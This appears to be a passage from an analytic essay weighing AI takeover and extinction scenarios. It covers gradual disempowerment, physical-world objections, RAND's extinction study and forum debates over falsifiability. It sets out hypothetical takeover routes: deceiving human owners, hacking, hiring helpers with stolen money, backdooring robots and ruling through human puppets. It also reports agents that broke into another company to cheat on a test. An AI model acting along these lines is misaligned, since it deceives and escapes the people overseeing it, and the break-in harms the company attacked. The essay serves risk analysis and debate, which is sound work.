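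Efforts to repair one institution can put more strain on another. For example, if a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income, it solves the problem of lost wages, but it also makes citizens dependent on the state at a time when the state no longer needs them.

The best real-world evidence for this argument comes from states funded by oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues point out that such governments can become less answerable to their citizens because they don't need their taxes. Norway, an encouraging exception, was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so good institutions can outlast the conditions that helped to create them. But Norway still needs its citizens to staff its ministries and police, and nobody has observed how a state behaves when it doesn't need people for anything.

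### A rising tide

An online commenter described a "rising tide" version in which AI needs no secrecy. An AI designs a data centre that robots can maintain, and human companies gladly buy and sell it and help with the work robots can't yet do. The robot sector grows faster than the rest of the economy, until it can outbid everyone else for security guards, lobbyists and media influence, and eventually for land. People lose their homes to something more like a powerful landlord than an invading army. The commenter compared this to the enclosures in early modern England, when landowners fenced off fields that villagers had shared.

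Suppose that the robot sector begins with 1% of all spending and grows by 30% a year, while human spending grows by 2%. The robot sector overtakes the human one after

ln(99) ÷ ln(1.30 ÷ 1.02) ≈ 19 years,

and after 28 years it accounts for 90% of all spending. People are then spending about 74% more than at the start. But if both sectors spend the same share of their money on land, and the amount of land is fixed, its price has risen about 17-fold. People can afford only a tenth of it.

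These growth rates are invented, and people could pass laws to keep farms and houses off the market. The example shows how a society can grow richer by most measures while its members lose access to something they need. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for a future in which people stay prosperous but lose their share of economic influence. In "absolute disempowerment", they struggle to get basic necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

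### Owners, voters and rival machines

The most obvious objection is that machines have owners. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes a kind of company run by AI agents, points out that governments could tax such companies and redistribute the money, and that an owner could take all the assets as dividends and close the company. People would also keep the right to vote and to regulate AI.

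These powers would probably stop an early attempt by one AI company to buy up land or politicians. They work less well if owners and officials rely on AI to tell them what is going on. In Christiano's scenario, investors still own their shares, but their advisers have misled them about what their money does. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which held most of the wealth when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Ownership would also protect only the people who owned something. If a few thousand shareholders kept control of the machines, most of humanity could lose its influence without an AI takeover.

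Competition among AIs protects better against a single AI that buys power than against growing dependence on AI. Rival systems would hold down that AI's profits, and their owners would have reason to expose it. But competition also pushes companies and governments to delegate to AI. A thousand AI companies could keep one another in check and still, together, outbid everyone else.

Other critics expect people to take control back. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people would have time to understand a slow problem and could use powerful AI to help them respond. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for showing society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise against it and sometimes reverse it.

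Jedlička is right that these scenarios pay little attention to how people might organise, though he overstates how passive people are in them. Christiano predicts that people will demand reform and says that some countries may slow down sharply, but he thinks those countries would quickly fall behind, economically and militarily. How quickly depends on the difference in growth. Suppose two countries start with equal economies and the cautious one grows by 2% a year. A rival growing by 5% needs about 24 years to become twice as large, which leaves time for treaties and changes of government. A rival growing by 30% needs less than three years.

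The difficulty of stopping matters as much as the time available. A hospital that has used AI for a year can go back to its old methods, but after 20 years it may have no staff who remember them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and limiting what AIs can own. They admit that such rules would mostly delay the problem, because the more profit a rule forbids, the harder companies will try to get around it.

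### Modest ability and a long wait

Economic dependence requires less superhuman ability than the other digital routes. The AI only has to do ordinary jobs well and cheaply enough that employers choose to install it, so it doesn't need to outwit a security team or persuade an engineer to betray the company. Large numbers of AI systems working at once make up for the limits of any single one.

Dependence also takes the longest, because it has to spread through most of an economy, including the physical work that software can't do. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, predicts that people will lose out to teams of humans and AI assistants before they have to compete with AI alone. Many workers would see this as ordinary competition from better-equipped colleagues.

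Even the longest scenario may take only decades. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who estimated a 50% chance that humanity gradually gives up control and dies out as a result. He thought the handover would most likely happen between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying in the following decade. This personal estimate depends on machines taking over every industry they need within a few years.

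### Whether it counts as a takeover

Karnofsky's and Greenblatt's definitions of takeover leave out most of this route, because people give up the power willingly. If a company replaces its managers with software and is pleased with the result, it is hard to say that this happened against human wishes.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a stricter test to separate dependence from disempowerment. People must have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and permanently lost any realistic way to regain it. An office that can't work without its software doesn't meet this test, but Christiano's example of the generals does if nobody can ever make the army obey again. By then it makes little difference that people agreed to each step, since they never agreed to the result.

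Matthew Barnett raised a different doubt in a comment on the forum post where Kulveit (2025) shared the paper. He suggested that a peaceful, gradual loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view. His main example, which Millidge had also used, was the aristocracy's loss of influence in the industrial revolution, which few people now regret. The comparison fits relative disempowerment fairly well but absolute disempowerment badly, because an aristocrat's children could go into business or take a job, while people whom machines had outbid for food and land might have nothing left to sell.

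## What the digital routes still need from the physical world

Persuasion, hacking and money give an AI power over things that people have built and still look after. An AI that steals billions from an exchange needs somebody to deliver what it buys, and one that outbids farmers for land needs workers or robots to do anything with it. The physical-world objection starts from this dependence. It contains four separate claims, and the newer stories deal with some of them much better than others:

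- software has no hands;
- language models lack a working model of physical reality;
- knowledge of the world comes from slow experiments;
- power rests on industry and logistics, the work of getting materials, parts and fuel to where people need them.

Not every sceptic argues about the physical world. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), the science writer Philip Ball wrote that the real counter-argument is "not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing". He thinks AI companies have set the terms of the debate, and he is dismayed that so few people ask where the forecasts of extinction come from. When the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a chance of more than 10% within a decade was "not unreasonable", the presenter only expressed shock. Ball is right that someone should have asked how it would happen, but knowing who gains from these forecasts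 doesn't help answer whether an AI could keep a power station running.

### Software without hands

In *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023), the economics writer Noah Smith listed six ways humanity could die out fairly quickly, including nuclear war, engineered disease, mass suicide and extermination by robots. He found no plausible way for a large language model (LLM) to cause any of them. "LLMs just talk like a human," he wrote. "That's all they do." He thought it would be absurd to put a chatbot in charge of nuclear weapons, and he saw no way for one to tell a robot what to do.

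Smith accepted that a chatbot might talk people into destroying themselves, but he thought it would have to make that one of its first harmful requests. If it began by telling someone to cut off a leg, everyone would hear about it and be on guard. This argument works against an AI that asks for obviously terrible things, but not against one that pays a stranger to collect a parcel, because that request wouldn't alarm anyone.

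Smith revised his view in early 2026. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, he wrote that he would still have been right if he had said "chatbots" instead of "LLMs". He had not foreseen that language models would write and run code on their own. That made him worry about food, since nearly every tractor and harvester in rich countries runs on software, and AI will soon write most of it. An AI that stopped the machines could starve people within weeks. He ranked this below the danger of a terrorist using AI and automated laboratories to make new diseases, because he expected that people could use a rival AI to repair the tractors. He still thought AI would need human agents in the physical world for years.

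The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a milder version of the objection in *Reform AI Alignment*. He divided people who worry about AI into "Orthodox" and "Reform" camps and put himself in the second. He described the Orthodox camp as believing that a superintelligence could work out by thought alone how to take control of whatever physical resources it needed, for instance by tricking a laboratory into making nanobots. Aaronson expected even a hostile AI to need a stable power supply, reliable connections to the physical world and probably some human allies. In March 2023, he acknowledged AI's spectacular progress and refused to join those who kept insisting it would never do the next thing, but he still didn't accept the story of nanobots turning everyone to goo.

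The stories that came later closely match Aaronson's requirements. Karnofsky's AIs find human allies and rent servers, and Sable recruits people online. A large theft would easily cover the cost of hiring helpers, most of whom would never need to know whom they work for. This answers the objection that software has no hands when the work is errands, laboratory work or small building projects, but not when it is industrial work that takes millions of people.

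### Whether a language model understands the physical world

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, has long argued that language models learn too little about the physical world to reach human-level intelligence. He often makes the point with a piece of arithmetic. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly two million bytes a second to the brain. The child has therefore taken in

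16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

through the eyes alone. By LeCun's reckoning, a large language model trains on about the same amount of text, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. The child learns from it how objects fall, slide and break. LeCun concludes that most of what people know about the physical world was never written down, so a model can't pick it up by reading more.

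Robots provide the most direct test. In March 2025 Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics, a robot-control model built on its language model Gemini 2.0. In demonstrations, robots running it folded origami and packed a snack into a plastic bag, following instructions in everyday language. Smith's remark that a language model can't tell a robot what to do is therefore out of date. But in *Updated thoughts on AI risk* he still called robotics "fairly rudimentary", and general maintenance is much harder than a short demonstration because a mistake at any step can spoil the whole repair. A robot that completed each step 95% of the time, with no second tries, would finish a 20-step repair only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

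These demonstrations weaken LeCun's claim without refuting it. Models that control robots usually learn from images and recorded movements as well as text, so their success is compatible with his view that text isn't enough. But it counts against the broader conclusion that the current kind of AI can't deal with physical objects.

An AI that works through people also needs much less physical understanding than one that works through robots. A human helper already knows how to grip a bottle, so the AI just has to know things like which bottle to order, how long delivery takes and what to do if the fridge fails, and people have written a great deal about such things. It would be worse at the unwritten skills of a particular chip factory or power station, but it can leave those to the staff as long as it rules through people. Lacking those skills becomes dangerous to the AI when it tries to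 replace the staff.

### Experiments that take time

An AI needs no laboratory to test a hacking method thousands of times on its own copy of the target, or to try out a sales pitch on thousands of people. The need for experiments, a strong objection to Yudkowsky's one-week schedule, is therefore hardly an obstacle in the early steps of the newer scenarios.

It returns as soon as the AI wants something physical that nobody has made before, such as an engineered disease or a robot that can repair other robots. Smith imagines virus laboratories with no people in them, but removing the people doesn't remove the waiting. Suppose that a share *w* of a project's time goes on physical tests and the rest on thinking. If an AI thinks *s* times as fast as people do, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

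1 ÷ (*w* + (1 − *w*) ÷ *s*).

If physical tests take up half of a project's time, an AI that thinks a million times faster than people can only halve the project's length, whereas if they take up a tenth, it can finish almost ten times faster. More laboratories would let the AI run more tests at once, but they wouldn't shorten a series in which each test depends on the result of the one before.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University apply a similar argument to the whole economy in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. *Lab vs. Life* quotes their expectation that AI's transformative effects will be slow, "on the timescale of decades", and contrasts it with *AI 2027*. If they are right, an AI that waits for people to automate the world will wait a long time. But their forecast is about businesses and governments adopting AI with ordinary caution. A government already under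 an AI's influence could skip the permits and consultations, though it would still have to test new machines.

The need for experiments is a smaller obstacle in the newer scenarios because it comes at a later step, when the AI has years, money and professional laboratories. In the 2008 scenario, the AI had to overcome it in its first week, with one untrained helper.

### Factories that people would notice

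Timothy B. Lee, the journalist who debated self-sufficiency with Cotra, objected to the part of Karnofsky's essay where the AIs acquire enough military equipment to overpower everyone else. He supposed the AI had a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers, then asked what it would do next.

An AI couldn't simply start building factories for killer robots. Almost every rich country requires a permit for a large factory, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive and ask what it was for. The workers would see what they were making, and some would tell the government. On a remote Pacific island, the AI would first have to build ports and an airport, and somebody would notice the deliveries. Small workshops scattered around the world might stay secret, but they would produce small arms, and Lee thought a global war would require heavier equipment.

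This is a strong objection to scenarios in which an AI arms itself in secret. It is much weaker against *AI 2027*, where governments ask for the robots, or against Karnofsky's version, where companies buy them and the AI only adds a back door. Lee himself thinks people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them, so he proposes keeping it away from weapons and essential infrastructure. He and the scenario writers disagree mainly about whether people will be that careful, which depends on politics and competition.

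### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

Michael Vermeer, a sceptic about extinction from AI, proposed that RAND try to prove people like him wrong. He explained in Scientific American that his team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They then looked for a counterexample in nuclear war, disease and climate change. They ignored whether an AI would want to kill everyone, and they didn't count disasters that left survivors who could rebuild the species.

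Nuclear war did not meet the test for an extinction threat. Even if an AI set off warheads over the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

The team was less sure about disease. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the RAND researchers could not determine whether an engineered pandemic was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out. Much of the difficulty would come after the outbreak, when the AI would have to hunt down isolated survivors while the people who maintained its power and computers were dying. The researchers expected the infrastructure that AI now depends on to shut down, and the pandemic would also take away any human helpers.

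Climate manipulation came closest to overturning the hypothesis. Ordinary global warming would leave people somewhere to live, if only near the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer wrote in Scientific American that a few hundred megatons of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, would leave no habitable place on Earth. The report called this a true extinction threat, though it was unclear how AI would help bring it about.

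The quantities suggest why. If an AI wanted to release 300 megatons over ten years, its factories would have to make

300,000,000 ÷ 3,650 ≈ 82,000 tonnes a day,

and it would have to hide both the factories and the warming from everyone who monitors the atmosphere. An AI with that much control over the chemical industry would already be close to running the world.

Vermeer's team set four conditions for an AI to succeed: it must have a motive, be able to persuade people to help it while hiding what it is doing, control key physical systems, and be able to survive without people. An AI could meet the second condition digitally, and hacking might meet the third, but persuasion, hacking and money would not let it survive without people. The report also considered combined attacks, such as a pandemic followed by nuclear strikes on the surviving towns, but these would make the killing more thorough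 without helping to keep the AI's machines running.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, argued in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that RAND had tested the wrong thing, because conquerors seldom kill everyone. The bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 of the Netherlands' nine million people, or roughly one in 7,800, and the country then surrendered.

The example shows that a takeover requires far fewer deaths than extinction. But the Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country, was supplied by German factories and railways, and could plainly have bombed another city. An AI's threat would be as persuasive only if people believed the AI could carry on after they stopped cooperating.

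### One country, then the rest

In Turchin's scenario without nanotechnology, an AI gains its own army and industry by taking control of one country before it attacks the rest. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* suggests that the AI might take the country by advising a candidate who wins an election, running an electronic system of government or staging a coup. It would then rule through human puppets, because nobody anywhere would be happy to learn that an AI was in charge.

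He argues that an AI that could do this once wouldn't take every country the same way, because governments differ too much. A secret adviser might suit North Korea, while the United States would need an elected puppet, and the AI would struggle to make all its coups succeed at once. It would also be vulnerable while it builds robots, since other AIs could use that time to take over other countries. The AI might try to slow them down with hacking and other secret operations abroad.

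The AI would probably build its robots underground, where they would be out of sight but unable to use sunlight. Some of the robots, along with hidden data centres, would have to survive a nuclear counterattack.

Turchin guesses that the building might take about a year. Suppose the AI starts with a million capable robots and needs one for each of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers. The number of robots would have to double about 12 times in that year (log₂ 3,500 ≈ 11.8), or about once a month. The AI could need fewer robots, since it has no people to feed or teach and could leave out restaurants, schools and most farms. If it needed only 35 million, about five doublings would be enough, and each could take ten weeks. Ten weeks is still extremely fast, because each doubling has to include the mines, power supply and chip factories, and people usually take years to build one chip factory.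 Turchin's year looks much too short unless people have already built most of the robot industry for their own purposes.

He argues that an AI would need robots that don't depend on humans only if it wanted to kill everyone and go on running the world afterwards. It could kill everyone without them if it didn't mind being destroyed too, and it could rule the world without them by making people work for it. Most press accounts of AI extinction leave the robots out, so they describe a disaster that would also destroy the AI.

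### Would logistics hold a superintelligence back?

In 2025 two people argued online about how long an AI could last if it killed everyone before it had the industry to sustain itself. The more sceptical of the two thought this was the main hidden disagreement about AI risk. Drexler's nanotechnology would let an AI make what it needed from local materials, without supply lines. Otherwise, the AI would need chips, robots and fuel from a global economy that its attack would wreck. The sceptic accepted that nanotechnology might be possible but expected it to take at least a year of real-world experiments. Game-playing AIs had learned quickly because they could lose millions of games without consequence, which is seldom possible in physical work.

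The other writer replied that an AI without nanotechnology could still earn or steal money, break into computers everywhere, and hire, bribe or threaten people into releasing new diseases. If the electricity grid then failed, the AI would need only one chip connected to a solar panel, and a remotely controlled robot that could collect more chips and panels and build more robots.

The sceptic objected that this ignored how fast things break. Without people, power grids would collapse within days, leaving the AI no electricity for repairs. The reply was that solar cells can last 30 years and chips for decades, especially if kept cool and free of dust. Chips would be in every street, with hundreds of millions more in data centres. Students had already built a clumsy $20,000 robot that could vacuum and cook when a person steered it. The AI could also make new chips with electron beams. This method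 is far too slow for human companies, but an AI in an empty world could make up for that by filling huge warehouses with the machines.

The sceptic then conceded that an AI with off-grid solar power could rebuild the supply chains, though "painfully and slowly". The sceptic still thought that automating the economy would be harder than killing everyone, and that the time needed for automation would give people a chance to stop a takeover.

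The exchange turned on an assumption that both writers had accepted for the sake of argument, that one chip could run a human-level AI. Today's best models are much larger. A server with eight AI chips, enough to hold a model of 500 gigabytes, draws about 10 kilowatts. A 400-watt solar panel produces about 68 watts on average once nights and clouds are taken into account, so each copy would need

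10,000 ÷ 68 ≈ 150 panels,

or the roofs of seven or eight houses, plus batteries. One robot could perhaps move them all, but it would have to know how to wire them safely, and it would need a working robot to repair it when it fell off a roof.

If an AI got through those first months, it would have decades to learn to make new chips, with no humans to interfere. Suppose it had gathered 100 million chips and half of those remaining failed every ten years. It would still have a million working chips after about 66 years.

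In *No, AI does not pose an existential risk to humanity* (2023), the political economist Blair Fix pointed out that matter can break down in countless ways but sustain itself in very few, and asked where the robots with self-repairing circuits were. Living things maintain themselves far better than any machine, but a robot doesn't have to heal its own circuits if another robot can replace them, so Fix's standard is too high. Robots don't meet the lower standard either. As of 2026, no one has shown a group of them maintaining a power supply, a data centre and one another for even a month without human help.

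The exchange is about an AI that has killed everyone. An AI that kept people alive and working would still have a functioning power grid and the world's factories, so it would have no supply problem until the workers rebelled. The sceptic guessed that an AI would more likely rise as Stalin did, by waiting, making alliances and taking over a state that other people had built.

### The five jobs without nanotechnology

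Turchin's five jobs for nanotechnology give a way to see how much of the physical work the newer stories have covered.

| Job | What digital routes supply | What people or ordinary robots could supply | What stays empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing unseen | Hidden copies, false identities, front companies | Small workshops and laboratories | A secret industry large enough to defeat or replace everyone |
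| Killing everyone at once | Access to laboratories and weapons systems | Engineered disease, drones | A way to reach isolated people at the same moment |
| Working without people | Nothing | Some factory work now, perhaps much more later | Power, chips and repairs with no human workers |
| Building quickly | Money, orders, designs | Contractors and factories, over months or years | Growth in days or weeks |
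| Better computing | Rented or stolen chips, more efficient software | New chip factories run by people | Molecular computers with their own energy supply |

An AI that aims only to rule doesn't need several of the entries in the last column. It doesn't have to kill everyone at once, and ordinary chips may be good enough. It can build slowly if nobody is trying to stop it, and openly if people want what it is building. The gaps in that column matter most to an AI that has to win quickly against people who know it is hostile.

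An AI would find it harder to do without self-sufficiency. Smith, like Cotra, describes this as a complete chain from mines to chips, data centres and robots. He thinks an AI would also need better long-term memory than current models have. Persuasion, hacking and money can give an AI influence over the people who run this chain, but they can't replace them. The claim that power rests on industry and logistics therefore now applies to a later step in a takeover, but it is as strong as when it applied to the first.

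Yudkowsky and Soares still fill the gap with advanced machinery. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, on their book's website, they say that the particular technologies in Sable's last chapter, including artificial ribosomes much like those in the 2008 scenario, are speculative. They are more confident that a superintelligence would develop technology close to the limits of physics. Writers who don't share that confidence have to rely on robots, which people would first have to build in large enough numbers.

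## Whether replacing the mechanism weakens the claim

When titotal published the case against diamondoid nanobots, one reader replied that an AI wouldn't need them, because highly engineered bacteria could kill everyone too. Another commenter thought this reply swapped one mechanism for another too easily, and used a story about a ship to make the point.

In the commenter's analogy, Alice says ten times that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode. Bob, an expert in thermodynamics and steel, explains why the boilers are fine. Alice answers that the ship will sink anyway because it will hit a sandbar. The commenter granted that Alice could still be right, but argued that people who notice her changing her reason should trust the prediction somewhat less, especially if she leads a group that exists to warn about the ship.

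One defender replied that the real prediction was sabotage. People kept asking how anyone could sabotage a ship, and an exploding boiler was one possible answer. Another defender replaced the saboteur with MacGyver, a television hero who can improvise his way out of anything. This defender put the chance of the ship sinking at 56.4% both before and after Bob spoke, because any change was too small to measure.

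The first commenter still objected that if people who fear MacGyver described the ten clearest ways he could sink the ship, and none would work, it would be strange to stay just as worried. And if ten failures count, one should presumably count a little. The defender replied that when an ordinary player predicts how a chess master will win, tries those moves and loses, the loss is little evidence of how well the master plays. That is fair for chess, because masters have a long record of winning. No superintelligence has a record, so examples make up much more of the evidence about what one could do.

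The ship story is unfair to Yudkowsky in two ways. He had already included hacking and manipulation in *AGI Ruin*, a year before titotal's 2023 critique, so he didn't turn to them in response to it. And nobody has fully ruled out nanotechnology, as CBN's experiments with carbon show. But nanotechnology was more than an illustration. Yudkowsky wrote that he used it because detailed analysis had found lower bounds on what it could do, and that these were "sufficient to carry the point".

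That makes his lower-bound argument depend on the chemistry. If problems with the chemistry cut nanotechnology's chance of success from 90% to 10%, the argument sets a lower bound of only 10%. The true chance could still be 90%, but showing that would require a different argument.

Yudkowsky claimed that an AI could gain overwhelming power without human infrastructure. Hacking, persuasion and money rely on that infrastructure, so a writer who substitutes them for nanotechnology is defending a weaker claim, unless the writer also explains how the AI becomes self-sufficient.

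### What a failed route costs

Suppose that nanotechnology would succeed with probability 0.3, that all other routes together would succeed with probability 0.4, and that the two are independent. The AI loses only if both fail, so its chance of winning is

1 − (0.7 × 0.6) = 0.58.

If nanotechnology turns out to be impossible, the chance that at least one route works falls from 0.58 to 0.40, which weakens the prediction but doesn't refute it. The drop is 0.18 rather than the full 0.3 assigned to nanotechnology, because in some cases another route would have worked anyway.

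The loss can be much smaller when there are many good routes. If ten independent routes each have a 0.2 chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89. Removing one route lowers this to 0.87, which is close to the defender's claim that the change is too small to measure. But once nine routes have been ruled out, the chance is only 0.2, and ruling out the last reduces it to zero.

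Real routes aren't independent, because they all need an AI that seeks power, hides its plans and gets difficult things right with little practice. If the chance of such an AI is 0.5, the total is 0.5 × 0.58 = 0.29, or 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20 without nanotechnology. Adding routes makes the conclusion depend less on any one of them, but it can never raise the total above 0.5. Ten routes with a 0.2 chance each give 0.45 instead of 0.89, and a hundred give only 0.50.

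It also matters why a route failed. The figure of 0.20 assumes that nanotechnology failed for a reason of its own, such as the difficulty of repairing a microscope tip on diamond. But dankrad's objection, that no mind can get a completely new machine right without experiments, would also apply to new robots and perhaps to new diseases. If people learn only that the nanotechnology route fails, and can't tell whether the chemistry or the shared premise is to blame, the chance of the shared premise drops from 0.5 to

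(0.5 × 0.7) ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) ≈ 0.41.

The total is then 0.41 × 0.4, or about 0.16. On the ship, if Bob found that the boilers were made of good steel, a saboteur could try something else, but if he found that nobody could get below deck, most of the other plans would fail too.

### Twenty scenarios at 1 to 2%

In another forum discussion, a commenter suggested nanobots and hacked nuclear weapons, and a sceptic dismissed both. The commenter lowered the chance for nanotechnology to perhaps 0.5% but said the debate wasn't about any particular scenario. With enough effort, the commenter said, they could probably think of about 20 ways for a superintelligence to destroy humanity. Each might have a 1 to 2% chance of working, and the commenter put the chance that at least one would work at around 10%.

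If the scenarios were independent, the answer would be higher:

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18% and 1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%.

The lower figure makes sense if the scenarios share a premise. Suppose that all 20 require an AI that can keep running without people, that the chance of this is 10%, and that each scenario would then have a 15% chance. Each has a 1.5% chance overall, as the commenter guessed, but together they give

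0.10 × (1 − 0.85²⁰) ≈ 9.6%.

Thinking of 20 more scenarios like these would only raise the total to just under 10%. Checking whether the 10% estimate for the shared premise is right would be more useful.

The commenter also asked whether the sceptic really believed the chance was zero, and concluded that it must be at least 10%. That doesn't follow, because a sceptic can think the chance is above zero but only one in a thousand. The 20 scenarios can't settle the matter, since the commenter hadn't written them down and the percentages were guesses.

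### The charge that nothing could refute it

In *The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence*, Hickey complained that whenever one route to extinction in Bostrom's book is ruled out, another appears, so no amount of evidence will ever be enough to refute it. Kokotajlo replied that Carlsmith had put the case as a chain of premises, and that evidence can change people's minds without strictly disproving a theory. He agreed that Bostrom's book would have been more impressive if it had made bold short-term predictions that came true.

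Richard Kennaway answered Hickey with a comparison to aeroplanes. A plane can fail in many ways, and preventing one fatal defect leaves others, but nobody calls safety engineering unfalsifiable for that reason. This is a good defence of reasoning from a list of possible failures. It doesn't help estimate how likely a takeover is, because engineers have records of how often parts fail and nobody has such records for takeovers.

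In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticized Yudkowsky and Soares more broadly. The three founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all valuable work. Their main target is the book's theory that AIs will develop alien goals, not the methods Sable uses. They call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions about future superintelligence but none about the systems that come before it. Millions of people use AIs every day, they point out, and rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everyone. They compare the reply that the AIs may be pretending to suspecting a colleague who brings in homemade cookies of planning to poison the office.

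S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, answered that no existing model could take over or survive without people, so a model that tried would gain nothing. That is a reasonable explanation for good behaviour, but someone who treats good behaviour as patience and bad behaviour as proof of hostility can explain anything. To make the theory testable, its supporters have to say in advance what they expect. If capable AIs wait until they can win, for example, clumsy early attempts at takeover should be rare. A clumsy attempt would then be evidence that AIs are hostile but not patient.

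The July attack on Hugging Face doesn't show which side is right. The agents broke into another company, which is alarming, but they did it to cheat on a test. Barnett and colleagues had listed this kind of cheating among the most plausible future risks. The attack fits less well with their confidence that developers can find and fix such problems from one version to the next, since OpenAI had seen earlier signs and missed what they meant.

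Another defence is that the charge applies equally to both sides. If one person predicts that a fire will grow and kill a dog, and another predicts that it will grow but the dog will survive, neither can prove the other wrong while the fire is still growing. A critic replied that the two positions aren't equal, because a prediction that something will happen someday is never disproved by its not having happened yet.

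Waiting does count for something if the person making the prediction gives a rate. Suppose that two theories start out equally likely, and that one gives takeover a 10% chance each year while the other gives it none. After five years without a takeover, the chance that the first theory is right has fallen from 50% to

0.9⁵ ÷ (0.9⁵ + 1) ≈ 37%.

But someone who expects a takeover only after AI passes some undated threshold loses nothing by waiting.

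### Checking *AI 2027* against events

Kokotajlo and his co-authors did give dates. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), and again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they compared the first months of their story with what had happened.

| Prediction in *AI 2027* | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 74.5% | AI Futures Project |
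| Yearly revenue of $18 billion for the leading company | About $20 billion | AI Futures Project |
| A $500 billion valuation in June 2025 | Reached by October | AI Futures Project |
| The leading company 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | 0–2 months | AI Futures Project |
| China merges its AI projects by mid-2026 | No sign of it | *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* |
| The best Chinese models about six months behind | About four months, on one measure | *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* |

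Overall, they estimated that measurable progress was about 65% of the predicted pace. Their later estimate was 70 to 90%, but by then they had dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 programming scores, so part of the increase may have come from changing what they counted. They said their biggest error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI. An outsider's scorecard, *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), rated 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track, and nine as not yet testable.

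A forecast is hard to disprove if its dates can keep moving, but AI 2027 sets some limits. It was published in April 2025, 21 months before the start of the year in which its AIs go from automating programming to superintelligence. At 65% of the predicted pace, those 21 months become about 32, so that year would begin in late 2027 and last until mid-2029. If AI is still far from automating programming by then, the forecast will have been wrong about more than the speed.

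These predictions are about how fast AI and the companies that make it will grow. Even if every one had come true, nobody would know whether two suspicious governments would keep handing power to an AI that was deceiving them.

### Steps that people can test, and steps they can't

The 2008 scenario also made one testable claim, that computers could solve protein folding, and AlphaFold 2 largely bore it out. But nobody was going to test its later steps, in which proteins made to order lead to a nanofactory. The newer scenarios use skills that companies already sell, so researchers can measure many of their early steps and may find evidence against them. In early 2026 AI Futures Project could not say how well AIs would hack on their own, but within months the performance of Claude Mythos and the July agents had made this fairly clear. Persuasion has worked less well than some people expected,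 since Kalla's stealth chatbot barely changed its users' views.

A detailed story also lets readers look for weak steps. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, noted that people could have stopped Sable at several points, by treating its strange new way of thinking as a warning, guarding its files better or tightening security at biological laboratories. Kraus also found it implausible that intelligence agencies would keep blaming Sable's attacks on human hackers. In the July attack, a similar case on a smaller scale, OpenAI did not at first realise that its own agents were responsible, but it worked this out in days.

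Engineered disease, which has replaced nanobots in many stories, is harder to examine in public. The reader who proposed bacteria under titotal's post declined to say what kind, because the details could help someone make them. Another reader joked that they knew how to stop any engineered bacteria but couldn't reveal that either. Outsiders can't check a danger or a defence that people keep secret. One suggestion was to explain the argument privately to a sceptic with relevant expertise whom both sides trust.

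Self-sufficiency is testable in principle. Engineers could seal off a small data centre with its own power supply and see how long robots kept it running. Success would show only that one small part of the supply chain could run without people, but repeated failures would be good evidence that an AI still needed them.

Nobody can safely test the last step. *AGI Ruin* calls this the problem of the "first critical try", because people can learn from the mistakes of weaker systems but not from one that kills everyone. Barnett and colleagues doubt that the line between the two is so sharp. They point out that nobody could easily shut down Microsoft, yet it can't take over the world, and they expect AIs to pass through a similar stage in which people can see problems and correct them. If they are right, people will be able to learn from failed or partial bids for power before any successful one.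 If AI improves very suddenly, or if AIs really do wait, there may be no earlier bids to learn from.

### Easy to believe

Changing the mechanism can also make a story too easy to believe. Most people have heard of hackers and online scams, and nobody has seen a nanobot, so an AI that pays strangers with stolen cryptocurrency sounds more realistic than one that builds machines in a beaker. This familiarity is weak evidence of whether the AI would succeed.

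People can mistake a more detailed version of a story for a more likely one, which psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. *For FAI* made this point about nanobots, and it applies equally to stolen cryptocurrency and hired laboratories.

Familiar steps can also make a story seem more likely than it is. A story that needs five steps, each with an 80% chance, has only about a 33% chance overall. A story that needs a single strange step with a 40% chance is more likely, although many readers would dismiss it and accept the first. Readers are especially likely to make this error with newer scenarios, because some writers chose the mechanisms partly for their believability.

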